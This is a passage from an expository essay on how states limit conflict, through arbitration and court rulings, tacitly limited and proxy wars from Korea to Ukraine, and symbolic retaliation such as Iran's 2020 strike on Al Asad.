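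If milder rules reduce the cost of a duel to 7, men go on fighting until support falls below about 23 per cent. Safer duels could therefore have kept the custom alive after most people had turned against it. This agrees with Shoemaker's finding that duellists in late eighteenth-century London performed for a shrinking audience while duelling remained common.

The collapse of duelling also suggests that duels were no longer preventing brawls and feuds by then, since there is little sign that gentlemen returned to brawling and feuding when duelling ended. Public violence by gentlemen in London had already declined sharply while duels were still common, and a gentleman who felt insulted in the 1850s could sue, write to a newspaper or let the matter drop.

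## Arbitration between states

No court has automatic power over two quarrelling governments, but they can agree to arbitration, in which they create a court for a single dispute. They choose the judges, or agree on who will choose them, and write down the question the judges must answer. They also promise in advance to accept the answer, called the *award*.

A mediator has less power than an arbitrator. He can carry messages and propose terms, but either side can reject the terms. A standing court such as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague already has judges and rules of procedure, so the two sides have little say over who hears the case. The court also needs their consent, but a state may have given it in a treaty signed long before the dispute.

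In medieval England, a sheriff gave the disputed land to the winner of a trial by battle, but states have no equivalent official to enforce a ruling. ICJ rulings are binding and without appeal, but The Straits Times' *Venezuela tells the World Court it has no jurisdiction* notes that the court relies on the UN Security Council to enforce them, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action. An arbitral tribunal usually dissolves soon after giving its award. Whether the losing state complies therefore depends mostly on how much defiance would harm its interests elsewhere.

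### The Alabama claims

In July 1862, during the American Civil War, the ship later named the *Alabama* left the Laird yard near Liverpool on what looked like a trial trip. The American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, had given the British government evidence that it was meant for the Confederacy, but the papers had gone to a law officer who had lost his sanity, and nobody read them for several days. The ship had gone by the time the order to stop it arrived. It took on guns in the Azores and captured more than sixty Northern merchant ships before an American warship sank it in 1864.

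The United States wanted compensation from Britain for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other British-built raiders. In 1869 the Senate rejected a first agreement by 54 votes to 1. Senator Charles Sumner put the private losses at about $15 million, but argued that Britain also owed $110 million for the decline of American shipping and $2 billion for prolonging the war. Some Americans thought Britain could settle the claims by ceding Canada.

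The two governments signed the Treaty of Washington in May 1871. In the treaty, Britain expressed regret for the ships' escape, "under whatever circumstances", without admitting fault. Each government named one arbitrator, and the king of Italy, the president of Switzerland and the emperor of Brazil named the other three. The treaty set three rules for the tribunal to apply. A neutral government had to use "due diligence" to stop anyone from fitting out a warship in its territory for use against a country with which it was at peace. It could not let either side in a war use its ports as a naval base or to obtain recruits and arms. It also had to use due diligence to make people within its jurisdiction respect these duties. Britain denied that the rules had been law in 1862, but agreed to let the arbitrators judge it as if they had been.

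This concession settled much of the case before the tribunal met. Under those rules Britain could hardly win on the *Alabama*, so the main questions left were how many of the other ships it was responsible for and how much it must pay. The arrangement nearly collapsed when the American written case revived the claim that Britain should pay for prolonging the war. No British government could have risked an award on that scale, so Britain's participation depended on a limit to what it could lose. In June 1872 the arbitrators announced that they would not consider such claims, the Americans agreed, and the case went on.

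The tribunal gave its award in Geneva on 14 September 1872. It held Britain responsible for the *Alabama* unanimously, for the *Florida* by four votes to one, and for part of the *Shenandoah*'s voyage by three to two. It ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold, close to Sumner's figure for private losses. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign and wrote a long dissent, though he urged his countrymen to respect the decision.

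Britain paid about £3.2 million in 1873, roughly 4 per cent of the government's annual revenue. A quarrel with the United States would have left Canada exposed while Russia and the new German Empire were both causing concern. Britain also had the world's largest merchant fleet and would suffer most in the next naval war if neutrals were free to build raiders for its enemies, so it had good reason to pay for a rule against the practice. The United States later lost a related arbitration over fishing rights, complained about the amount, and paid Britain $5.5 million in 1878.

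The case became the standard example of arbitration preventing a war, but it is uncertain how close the two countries were to war. By 1871 both governments wanted to end the dispute, and money could settle it.

### The Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile both claimed Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near Cape Horn. Chile held them. In 1971 the two countries gave the dispute to five judges of the International Court of Justice, who sat as a separate arbitral court. An old treaty made the British Crown the formal arbitrator, but the Queen could only approve or reject the judges' decision. She announced the decision in May 1977, and it awarded all three islands to Chile.

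Argentina declared the award void in January 1978. The islands were worth little, but whoever owned them could claim a large area of the South Atlantic, and Argentine governments had long held that Chile should have no foothold in that ocean. Argentina worried most about how the sea beyond the islands would be divided, but the judges had been asked about the channel and the islands and had no authority to divide that sea.

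Talks during 1978 failed, and Argentina's military rulers prepared to seize islands in the area just before Christmas. Chile also mobilised. Pope John Paul II then offered to send an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, and both governments accepted. On 8 January 1979 they signed an agreement in Montevideo to refrain from using force and to ask the Pope to mediate.

Unlike the judges, the Pope could propose trading one thing for another. The 1984 treaty left the islands with Chile, as the award had done, but gave Argentina most of the disputed sea and limited the waters that Chile could claim from the islands. Both countries were largely Catholic, so their leaders could present a concession as a response to the Pope and avoid seeming to yield to the enemy. Because either side could still say no, Argentina could take part without risking a second defeat.

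The mediation depended heavily on outside events. The Pope proposed terms in December 1980, and Chile accepted them, but Argentina's rulers never did. They lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982 and gave up power the following year. Their elected successor, Raúl Alfonsín, put the treaty to a referendum in November 1984. About four in five voters supported it, but the Senate approved it by only one vote. The Pope's main achievement may have been to keep the two armies apart until Argentina had a government that wanted to settle.

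The rejected award probably had some influence too. In *Bringing Law to the Table* (2013), Huth, Croco and Appel argue that international law can give negotiators a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to settle on. They expect a state with a clearly stronger legal claim to press for better terms and get them. After the 1977 award, it was hard to imagine Chile signing a treaty that didn't give it the islands.

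### A final decision that Ethiopia did not carry out

Ethiopia and Eritrea fought from 1998 to 2000 over their border, including the small town of Badme. Tens of thousands of soldiers died. In the Algiers Agreement of December 2000, the two governments agreed to let a five-member commission decide where the border lay. Each side chose two members, and those four chose the president. The commission had to apply colonial treaties and could not adjust the line to make it fairer. Both governments agreed that its decision would be "final and binding".

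The commission announced the line on 13 April 2002. Ethiopia at first told its people that it had won, because the ruling did not say plainly which side Badme was on, but the coordinates put the town in Eritrea. In September 2003 Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, wrote to the Security Council to reject this part of the decision and ask for another way to settle the border. A year later Ethiopia accepted the ruling "in principle" but wanted talks before carrying it out. Eritrea refused to discuss a line that was supposed to be final. The commission could not get its surveyors onto the ground, so in November 2007 it declared the border marked by coordinates on a map and ended its work.

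Ethiopia had little need to start another war, because its troops already held Badme. Ethiopia satisfied the acceptance condition in the narrow sense that it did not go back to fighting, but Eritrea still did not get the town. Argentina, by contrast, would have had to attack to take the islands, because Chile held them. When the loser holds the disputed territory, an award needs something that penalizes the loser for staying.

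The ceasefire agreement of June 2000 provided for Security Council measures against a side that broke its commitment. The Council urged Ethiopia to comply but never penalized it for refusing. Ethiopia was a valued partner against armed Islamists in Somalia, whereas Eritrea had few allies, and the UN imposed sanctions on it in 2009 for other reasons.

In 2018 Ethiopia's new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said his government would accept the decision in full, and the two countries declared the war over. Ethiopian troops still did not hand over Badme, which the decision had awarded to Eritrea. Eritrean forces took control of the town after war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, eighteen years after the decision.

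### Counting compliance

Failures on this scale are a minority of the rulings scholars have counted. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, looked at every decision on land, rivers or sea by the ICJ and its interwar predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. They counted a decision as a success if both sides accepted its terms and carried them out.

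| Subject | Decisions | Both complied | Both complied after further litigation | Not complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Rivers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sea | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 25 | 3 | 1 |

The one failure was a dispute between two democracies over a dam project on the Danube, which Hungary had abandoned and Slovakia had continued in altered form. In all nine cases between two undemocratic governments, both sides eventually complied, so good relations among democracies do not fully explain the record.

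Some of the successes are open to question. In two rulings in 1974, the court held that Iceland could not unilaterally shut British and West German trawlers out of a fishing zone. Iceland had denied the court's jurisdiction and sent nobody to argue its case. The following year it claimed a much larger zone, and in the winter of 1975–76 its patrol boats and British frigates collided repeatedly. Mitchell and Hensel count both rulings as complied with. Counting them as failures would lower the share of rulings that the parties eventually carried out from 97 to 90 per cent.

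Compliance with a ruling may not last. Thailand withdrew from the temple of Preah Vihear after the International Court of Justice awarded it to Cambodia in 1962, but the two armies fought near the temple between 2008 and 2011 and again along their border in 2025.

Later cases have gone less smoothly. One case still pending in 2007 ended in 2012, when the court confirmed Colombia's ownership of several Caribbean islands but gave Nicaragua much of the sea around them. Colombia withdrew from the treaty under which it had accepted the court's authority, and its president said the ruling could not take effect without a new treaty. Kenya rejected a 2021 ruling on its sea border with Somalia. China refused to take part in an arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and rejected the 2016 award. In all three cases, one government brought the dispute to judges against the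 other's wishes, relying on consent the other had given earlier and in more general terms.

### The cases that never reach a judge

A compliance rate covers only disputes that went to judgment, and governments may send only those they would not fight over. This selection can make the rate much higher than it would be if every dispute went to court. Suppose there are 60 mild border disputes and 40 severe ones, and losers would accept 95 per cent of rulings in the mild disputes and half in the severe ones. If governments send 27 mild disputes and 3 severe ones to court, about 90 per cent of the losers will comply. If they sent all 100, 77 per cent would. The 90 per cent also does not show how many wars the court prevented, since the parties to the mild disputes might never have fought.

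The cases that Mitchell and Hensel had to leave out suggest that something like this happens. In six, the court found that it could not hear the case. These include British applications against Argentina and Chile over Antarctica, and Greece's application against Turkey over the Aegean seabed, a dispute that brought the two countries close to war more than once.

But states have sometimes taken serious disputes to court. Libya and Chad had fought for years before they asked the ICJ to decide who owned the Aozou Strip. Libya, which held the strip, lost the case in February 1994 and withdrew by the end of May while UN observers watched. Nigeria and Cameroon had exchanged fire over the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula before the court awarded it to Cameroon in 2002. Nigeria withdrew its troops in 2006, after the UN brokered a timetable and Western governments agreed to witness it. Like Ethiopia, both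 losing states held the disputed land, but they gave it up. Libya was also under UN sanctions at the time and badly needed better relations abroad.

### Courts as political cover

A leader may go to court because the dispute matters too much at home for him to compromise openly. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argue that a ruling gives such a leader political cover, because he can tell his opponents that judges ordered the concession. Suppose a president loses 40 points if a border stays unsettled and 20 if he gives up the land. If he gives it up in negotiations, his opponents impose a penalty of another 30, for a total loss of 50, so he prefers the unsettled border. If a court orders the same concession and the penalty at home is only 10, he loses 30 in total, so he is better off going to court even if he loses the case, and he may win it.

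Allee and Huth tested the idea on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory. Leaders turned to courts or arbitrators more often when they were highly accountable to political opponents and when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public. This is evidence against the simplest version of the selection effect, in which only trivial disputes reach a judge. It does not rule out selection altogether, because a dispute can matter to voters and still be unlikely to cause a war.

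Simmons (2002), in *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, reached a similar conclusion about who arbitrates. Governments that could not get their own political systems to approve concessions were more likely to commit to arbitration. They had a reason to want the dispute settled, because an open quarrel over a border deprives both countries of opportunities. Simmons explains compliance as a trade-off between the value of the lost territory and the damage that defiance does to a government's reputation at home and abroad. Britain's payment in 1873 fits this well. So does Ethiopia's refusal, since giving up a town for which so many soldiers had died would have been hard for the government to defend at home, and refusing did it little harm abroad.

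Simmons had earlier studied the border dispute between Ecuador and Peru in *Territorial Disputes and Their Resolution*. The two countries had disputed their Amazon frontier since the nineteenth century, and a war over it in 1995 killed or injured more than a thousand people, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Boundary Disputes*. By 1998 the presidents had agreed on nearly everything except where the border should run. Both congresses then voted to accept the decision of four outside governments before seeing it, so neither president had to propose a concession himself. The four governments put the border where Peru wanted it but gave Ecuador, as private property, one square kilometre at Tiwinza, where Ecuadorian soldiers had held out.

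Latin America is a favourable place to test arbitration. Its states have arbitrated unusually often, but *Boundary Disputes* also describes the Americas as comparatively free of war between states. If governments there seldom fight over borders anyway, peace after an award is weaker evidence that the award caused it.

### Guyana and Venezuela

One Latin American award is still in dispute because Venezuela claims the Essequibo, the western two-thirds of Guyana. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guyana, Venezuela, and the Essequibo* describes how Britain, which ruled Guyana at the time, agreed to arbitrate in 1897 under American pressure. The tribunal had two British judges, two Americans and a Russian president, but no Venezuelan. On 3 October 1899 it gave Venezuela the mouth of the Orinoco and Britain most of the rest, without giving reasons.

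Venezuela accepted the award for six decades, then declared it void in 1962. It relied on a 1944 memorandum by Severo Mallet-Prevost, an American lawyer who had represented it before the tribunal. In the memorandum, which became public in 1949 after his death, he wrote that the award came from a political deal. Guyana's lawyers say no other evidence supports the memorandum. Whether or not his account is true, the timing resembles Powell's problem of shifting power. Venezuela had faced the British Empire in 1899, but by 1962 it could expect to face a small, newly independent neighbour.

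The 1966 Geneva agreement between Venezuela and Britain let the UN Secretary-General choose a method of settlement if talks failed. The talks failed, and in 2018 the Secretary-General chose the International Court of Justice. Guyana asked the court to confirm the 1899 award. Venezuela said that it had never consented to the court's jurisdiction, but in December 2020 the court held that it had consented through the Geneva agreement. In *Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899 (Guyana v. Venezuela)* (2023), the court also rejected Venezuela's argument that the case could not proceed without Britain.

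The dispute became more dangerous while the case went on. Guyana had found oil offshore in 2015. Marine Link's *Guyana Opposes Venezuela's Claim on Oil-Rich Esequibo Region* (2026) reports that Venezuelan voters rejected the court's jurisdiction in a 2023 referendum and backed a new Venezuelan state in the Essequibo, which their government created the next year. Fears of an invasion eased after the two presidents met and promised not to use force. In May 2025, the court ordered Venezuela not to hold elections in the region, and Venezuela rejected the order.

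American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, but the interim government kept the country's border claim against Guyana. It sent lawyers to the final hearings in The Hague from 4 to 11 May, while insisting that this did not mean it recognised the court. Guyana's attorney general said that month that he expected a ruling by January 2027 (Kaieteur News, 2026). On 20 November the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, again refused to accept any decision of the court, according to *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (The Rio Times, 2026). Guyana's president said that everyone would have to accept the ruling.

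If the International Court of Justice upholds the 1899 boundary, Venezuela will already hold a small piece of the land awarded to Guyana, as Ethiopia did in its dispute, but like Argentina it will not hold the rest. Its army has occupied the eastern half of Ankoko Island, in a border river, since 1966, and Guyana's Department of Public Information says in *Guyana asks ICJ to order Venezuela to withdraw from Ankoko* (2026) that it has built a base and an airstrip there. Venezuela can ignore that part of a ruling by staying where it is. It would have to invade to take the rest of the Essequibo, and the position of the United States probably deters that more than the court does. In November the American embassy in Guyana said that the 1899 award should stand unless a competent legal body set a new boundary or both countries agreed to one. The embassy was responding to reports that an American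 official had suggested giving Venezuela control of part of the region. The official denied suggesting this.

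## Limited wars and proxy wars

Governments that refuse to put a dispute before judges may still fight over it with less than their full strength. In a *limited war*, they avoid using some weapons or attacking some places. In a *proxy war*, an outside power arms, pays or advises people who are fighting its rival or its rival's allies, and mostly keeps its own army out of the fighting. During the Cold War, both practices took the place of a general war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

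### The limits in Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. An American-led United Nations force drove the invaders back and advanced towards the Yalu River, the border with China. That autumn China sent in several hundred thousand soldiers, who pushed the UN force south again. By mid-1951 the front had settled close to where the war began, and two more years of fighting hardly moved it.

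Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages from *Arms and Influence*, in which Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied threats and bargaining, described the limits of the Korean War. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu. Its enemies did not attack its bases in Japan or the vital southern port of Pusan, and they attacked its ships only with guns on shore. (North Korean biplanes raided airfields and fuel dumps in South Korea at night, though Schelling thought the enemy had bombed nothing there.) He wrote that the fighting within these limits was as intense as in the world wars.

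Other possible limits failed. Each side crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas, and China's entry made the war much larger. American bombers destroyed most of the North's cities and, in May 1953, attacked dams that irrigated its rice fields. Truce talks did not limit troop numbers either. The communist armies in Korea grew from 509,000 to 947,000 in the first year of talks, according to *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, a secret American intelligence estimate of July 1952 that the U.S. State Department later published.

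An army may spare a target because it cannot reach it, so estimates of its strength help to separate restraint from weakness. During the Korean War, American analysts thought the Chinese navy was capable of little more than surprise raids, so the safety of American ships was weak evidence of restraint. But they also thought that China and its allies had enough aircraft to strike UN troops, forward airfields and targets in South Korea, which meant that the communist side was holding back in the air.

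### Why the limits were so simple

The two sides never negotiated these limits but reached them through what Schelling called *tacit bargaining*, in which each side shows by its actions what it will refrain from doing as long as the other does the same. Actions can't convey detailed terms, so a limit has to be one that both sides will notice and interpret alike. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, whereas "a few nuclear weapons, on soldiers only" would leave the two sides guessing how many were allowed, and how near to a village. In the Second World War, the European armies refrained from using gas against each other under a similarly simple rule, though other rules might have been fairer or made more military sense.

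Schelling (1980) explained why such limits are attractive in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If troops retreat to a river, both armies can expect them to make a stand there. If they retreat a mile beyond it, nobody can tell where they will stop. Similarly, a bargainer who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly refuse to go lower, while one who comes down to 49 seems likely to keep conceding. The Yalu was conspicuous both as a river and as a national border.

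A conspicuous limit does not have to affect both sides equally. In the Korean War, the limit at the Yalu River protected airfields and supply depots in Manchuria, the region of China to its north, while the UN force had safe bases in Japan. Either side could have hurt the other by attacking these sites, but it would then have exposed its own to attack. Fear of losing this protection enforced the limits, much as fear of retaliation restrains animals with dangerous weapons.

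This is a better explanation of why limits last than of why armies cross them. Schelling distinguished crossing a limit to punish an opponent's breach from crossing it to avoid defeat. He thought China had entered the Korean War to stop the United States from conquering all of Korea, since no particular American breach had provoked it. A tacit limit is therefore weakest when one side is about to lose something it cares about more than the limit.

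Schelling also thought that a limit grows stronger when countries keep to it. If the United States had used nuclear weapons in Korea, governments would have expected to see them in later wars. Each war fought without them made their use more shocking. This is plausible, though the record doesn't show how much of the restraint came from precedent and how much from fear of retaliation, which grew as both sides built more bombs.

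### The secret air war

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling doubted that a general war would follow if American and Soviet soldiers fought each other, as some people believed. When the book appeared, the public did not know that American and Soviet pilots had already fought each other for more than two years.

Soviet fighter regiments began flying from Manchuria in November 1950. The pilots wore Chinese uniforms, but the historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the Americans soon identified them, because they could hear Russian on the radio and knew that China had no trained fighter pilots. In July 1952, American analysts described a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) cites an intelligence review from the same month that estimated there were 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet military personnel in the war. In Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on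 Secret Wars* (2020), the political scientist John Schuessler gives a total of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel over the whole war. Soviet records credit these forces with shooting down 1,097 aircraft, far more than the Americans recorded losing in air combat.

Neither government told the public. Carson calls the American silence *collusion*, meaning that one government detects another's secret intervention and chooses not to expose it. He gives two reasons why rivals might do this. Secrecy protects leaders from people at home who would demand a stronger response. A government that hides its intervention also shows its rival that it cares enough to take part but wants to avoid an open challenge.

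Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department during the war, gave direct support for the first reason. He said later that if the facts had come out, the American public "would demand retaliation", according to the Korean War Educator. Nitze was looking back, and officials tend to remember their secrecy as prudent, but Weathersby also thinks President Truman kept quiet to avoid an outcry.

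The silence depended on where the Soviet pilots flew. Carson told the University of Chicago (2020) that Washington could tolerate flights that saved North Korea from defeat. He thinks Washington might well have exposed the pilots if they had attacked American troops behind the front. According to the July 1952 estimate, Soviet leaders would expect little risk from sending more pilots over North Korea, but a grave risk of global war from sending them over UN-held territory.

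Carson's theory correctly predicts 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, from the Spanish Civil War to Afghanistan. Dan Reiter, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that a government can hide only a fairly small force. China needed a huge army to drive the Americans back, so it had to intervene openly, although it called its soldiers "volunteers". Schuessler questions why, in Carson's theory, so many people at home would demand a wider war if everyone knows it would be a disaster. This may be partly because they demand retaliation for dead pilots without thinking much about the war that might follow.

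Secrecy is also a problem in a democracy, because voters cannot judge a war whose main danger their leaders have hidden. It has also become harder to maintain. Winter-Levy (2019) notes in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* that commercial satellites, smartphones and amateur investigators expose many covert operations that only a rival's spies would once have noticed.

### Safer at the top, more dangerous below

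If neither of two rivals dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller one. Political scientists call this the *stability-instability paradox*, and Glenn Snyder gave the best-known account of it in 1965. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the following year Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and seized heights near Kargil. India fought to recover them but forbade its air force to cross the line. The war stayed limited and killed about a thousand soldiers.

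The paradox is a form of moral hazard, but a small war can still become a nuclear one without anyone intending it, and that risk usually grows with the force used. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Robert Powell models how states weigh this risk against a better chance of winning if the war stays limited. A state in his model uses more force when doing so adds little risk, so a weaker state can gain by making the risk rise faster as its opponent uses more force. Pakistan's short-range nuclear missiles, which it might fire at an invading army, seem to serve this purpose against India's larger forces.

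*Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (Kenkel and Schram, 2024) gives a numerical example of a similar choice. A state is defending something worth 100. A mild response would save 40 of it but carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophic war, while a strong response would save 75 but carry a 20 per cent risk. If war is worth −200 to the state, the mild response has an expected value of 28 and the strong one 20, so the state chooses the mild one.

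Now suppose that better communications halve the strong response's risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent. Its expected value rises to 47.5, so the state switches to it. Although the strong response is safer than before, the overall risk of catastrophe doubles from 5 to 10 per cent because the state is now willing to use it.

Kenkel and Schram show that in a pure test of nerves, where the only drawback of a move is the risk it creates, the state that minds war less will run more risk and do better on average. This can reverse when the moves themselves take substantial resources. A state with strong armed forces may fear a big war less but also find a mild response easy to carry out, so it has less reason to try a riskier one. They argue that much Cold War conflict was of this second kind. In the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, for instance, the West's ability to supply the city by air mattered more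 than a test of nerves.

### When a costlier war is more likely

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) asked how the chance of war changes as war becomes more destructive. In their game, each of two states decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to claim more of a disputed territory. If only one makes a claim, the other can give way or fight, and the claimant asks for the most the other will concede. If both make claims, they go to war. Making a claim also harms each state by an amount only that state knows, or may benefit it if defiance is popular at home.

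A simplified case shows how the result works. Two equally strong states each hold 50 units of land, all equally valuable, and striking first gives no advantage. If war would cost each side 10, a state that resisted a claim could expect 40 (half of 100, less 10), so a rival can take 10 units from it without a fight. If war would cost 50, resisting is worth nothing, and the rival can take all 50. Suppose the private cost of a claim is equally likely to be anywhere between −60 and 60. The chances of war are then:

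| Cost of war to each side | Land a lone claimant gains | Chance of war | Average war damage to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 30 | 30 | 36% | 10.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 42% | 20.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 25% | 25.0 |

War becomes more likely as the losses it would cause rise to 50, because a frightened opponent concedes more, which makes claims more tempting. Beyond 50, the opponent has nothing left to concede, so greater losses only make a clash worse, and both states become more cautious.

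Making war milder can therefore make it more or less frequent, depending on how destructive it was to begin with. Halving the damage a war does from 100 to 50 raises the chance of war from 25 to 42 per cent, though the expected damage still falls a little. Cutting the damage further, to 10, reduces both the chance of war and the expected damage. Expected damage need not fall in every such game, since milder injuries left the animals in the Hawk–Dove game worse off.

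Baliga and Sjöström suggest that their result may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars, including Korea and Vietnam. But their game has only one kind of war, so although it can explain why a state might risk a challenge when the worst outcome is terrible, it can't explain why the fighting in Korea stopped at the Yalu.

### Who paid

The limits on the Korean War protected people outside Korea. Estimates of the death toll are rough, but most fall between two and three million, and most of the dead were Korean civilians. If two million were Korean, about one in fifteen of the peninsula's people died. China lost at least 180,000 soldiers. The United States lost about 36,600 people, or one in 4,000 of its population, and the Soviet Union lost about 300.

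Losses in the war in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 were similarly unequal. The Soviet army fought openly, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan armed the resistance. Estimates of Afghan deaths range from about half a million to two million, and more than five million people fled the country. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died. The United States spent roughly $3 billion and lost almost nobody in the fighting.

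A war like this could easily meet the entry condition for its sponsors, since the alternative was a war between nuclear powers. Most Koreans and Afghans had no say. But the wars also had local causes. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, pressed Stalin for permission to invade the South, and Afghans had rebelled against their communist government before the Soviet army arrived. Some fighting would probably have happened without sponsors, so the death tolls do not measure the harm the sponsors added.

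Studies of how long civil wars last give some idea of that harm. Patrick Regan examined 150 internal conflicts between 1945 and 1999, of which 101 drew outside intervention, and found that intervention tended to prolong them. Dylan Balch-Lindsay and Andrew Enterline found that wars lasted especially long when outsiders supported both sides about equally. David Cunningham found that wars also lasted especially long when an outside state pursued its own aims, because a settlement then had to satisfy one more party. But Paul Collier and two colleagues found that military intervention on the rebels' side shortened wars, presumably because it helped the rebels win.

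Outsiders may be drawn to wars that would have been long anyway, which complicates these findings. Still, balanced support plausibly prolongs a war. Armies often stop fighting when they run out of money, weapons or recruits, and a sponsor can supply money and weapons at little risk to its own citizens.

### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested many of these limits again. Ukraine is fighting for its own survival, so "proxy war" describes its supporters' position better than its own. Kenkel and Schram argue that those supporters accepted some risk of a wider war and sent weapons to help Ukraine fight, rather than to win a test of nerves with Russia.

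President Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight and refused to have NATO, the Western military alliance, close Ukraine's skies to Russian aircraft. In March 2022 the United States turned down a Polish plan to supply Ukraine with fighter jets. When the United States sent HIMARS rocket launchers that June, Ukraine promised not to use them to fire into Russia. The Pentagon secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire longer-range missiles, so the limit did not depend entirely on Ukraine's promise.

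| Limit | In 2022 | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Russia made threats but did not use them | Still unused |
| NATO troops in open combat | Ruled out | Still ruled out; European governments offered troops only for after a ceasefire |
| Open Russian attacks on supply bases in NATO countries | None | None, but Russian drones had entered Poland, and Western governments blamed Russia for sabotage |
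| Western tanks and fighter jets | Refused | Delivered, tanks from 2023 and F-16s from 2024 |
| American missiles fired into Russia | Forbidden | Allowed near the border from May 2024 and at longer range from that November, with American approval |

Limits of degree, such as how far a missile could fly or how near the border its target had to be, gave way one after another, while the limits that held were mostly all-or-nothing. Schelling would have predicted roughly this pattern. It does not prove that simplicity protected the limits that held, since breaking them would also have been the most dangerous step.

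National borders gave less protection than they had in Korea. Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 it used drones to attack bombers at bases deep inside Russia. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. In October 2025 President Trump declined to supply Ukraine with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a much longer range than anything the United States had sent.

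Some direct involvement stayed half hidden, as Carson's theory would suggest. American documents that leaked in 2023 listed 97 special forces personnel in Ukraine from NATO countries that had not announced their presence. By contrast, South Korea and the United States publicly accused North Korea in October 2024 of sending thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia. The next month Washington let Ukraine fire longer-range missiles into Russia, a decision officials described as partly a response to the North Korean deployment. Here escalation followed exposure, though Ukraine had been asking for that permission for months. North Korea and Russia did not confirm the deployment until April 2025.

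These limits made the war less dangerous for Ukraine's supporters than for Ukraine. By late 2025 the United Nations had verified more than 14,000 civilian deaths there, and outside estimates put the number of soldiers killed on both sides in the hundreds of thousands.

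## Symbolic retaliation between states

After a single attack, a government can sometimes avoid war altogether by hitting back with little damage. This *symbolic retaliation* shows people at home that their government responded, but gives the enemy little reason to strike again. Two duellists could both be satisfied after exchanging harmless shots for much the same reason.

In a dissertation on how states respond to aggression, Koh (2016) describes how a leader has to balance the risk of looking easy to exploit after letting an attack pass against the risk of starting an unwanted war by hitting back hard. Suppose a leader would lose 30 units of support at home by doing nothing. A damaging strike would avoid that loss but carry a 25 per cent chance of a war equivalent to losing 200, for an expected loss of 50. A nearly harmless strike might lose 5 at home and carry a 2 per cent risk of the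 same war, for an expected loss of 9. The nearly harmless strike remains the best choice unless its risk of war rises above 12.5 per cent, or the public is so unimpressed that the loss at home rises above 26.

A state can lower the risk of war by warning the enemy, which lets it move people out of the way, or by choosing a target built to withstand attack, such as an air base. Afterwards the government claims success at home, even if the strike did little damage, and announces that it considers the matter closed. Georgetown Security Studies Review gives the example of Israel's military chief, Herzi Halevi, who presented a strike with very little military effect as proof that his forces could reach the enemy at any time. Such boasts carry some risk, because the enemy's public can hear them too.

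### Al Asad, January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, the general in charge of Iran's operations abroad. Five days later Iran fired sixteen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq, mainly Al Asad, which housed about 1,500 American troops. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Retaliation* (2025), Iran had warned the Iraqi government and probably expected it to tell the Americans. American intelligence also gave the troops time to leave or take shelter.

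The missiles killed nobody. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later said the missiles might have killed 100 to 150 Americans without the evacuation. Iran therefore showed restraint more by giving a warning than by its choice of weapons.

Iran claimed to have inflicted heavy losses, while its foreign minister said that its response was complete and that it did not want war. President Trump said that no Americans had been harmed, and The Washington Times (2020) reported that he decided against military retaliation. The official count of brain injuries then rose in stages to 109, according to Forces News' *Al Asad Air Base defences being strengthened*, and finally to 110. Some soldiers had no symptoms for several days, so Trump made his decision before anyone knew how many were hurt, and he might have found it harder to defend if he had known.

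The worst harm happened in Iran. A few hours after the missile launch, an Iranian air-defence crew was expecting an American counter-attack, which never came. The crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a hostile target and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had left its civilian airspace open, and its government denied responsibility for three days.

The two governments stopped attacking each other openly, but Iran began a covert campaign to kill American officials involved in Soleimani's death. Its allied militias in Iraq also kept attacking American forces, mostly by bombing supply convoys run by Iraqi contractors. This let the militias claim to be fighting the Americans while endangering other Iraqis.

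### Israel and Iran in 2024

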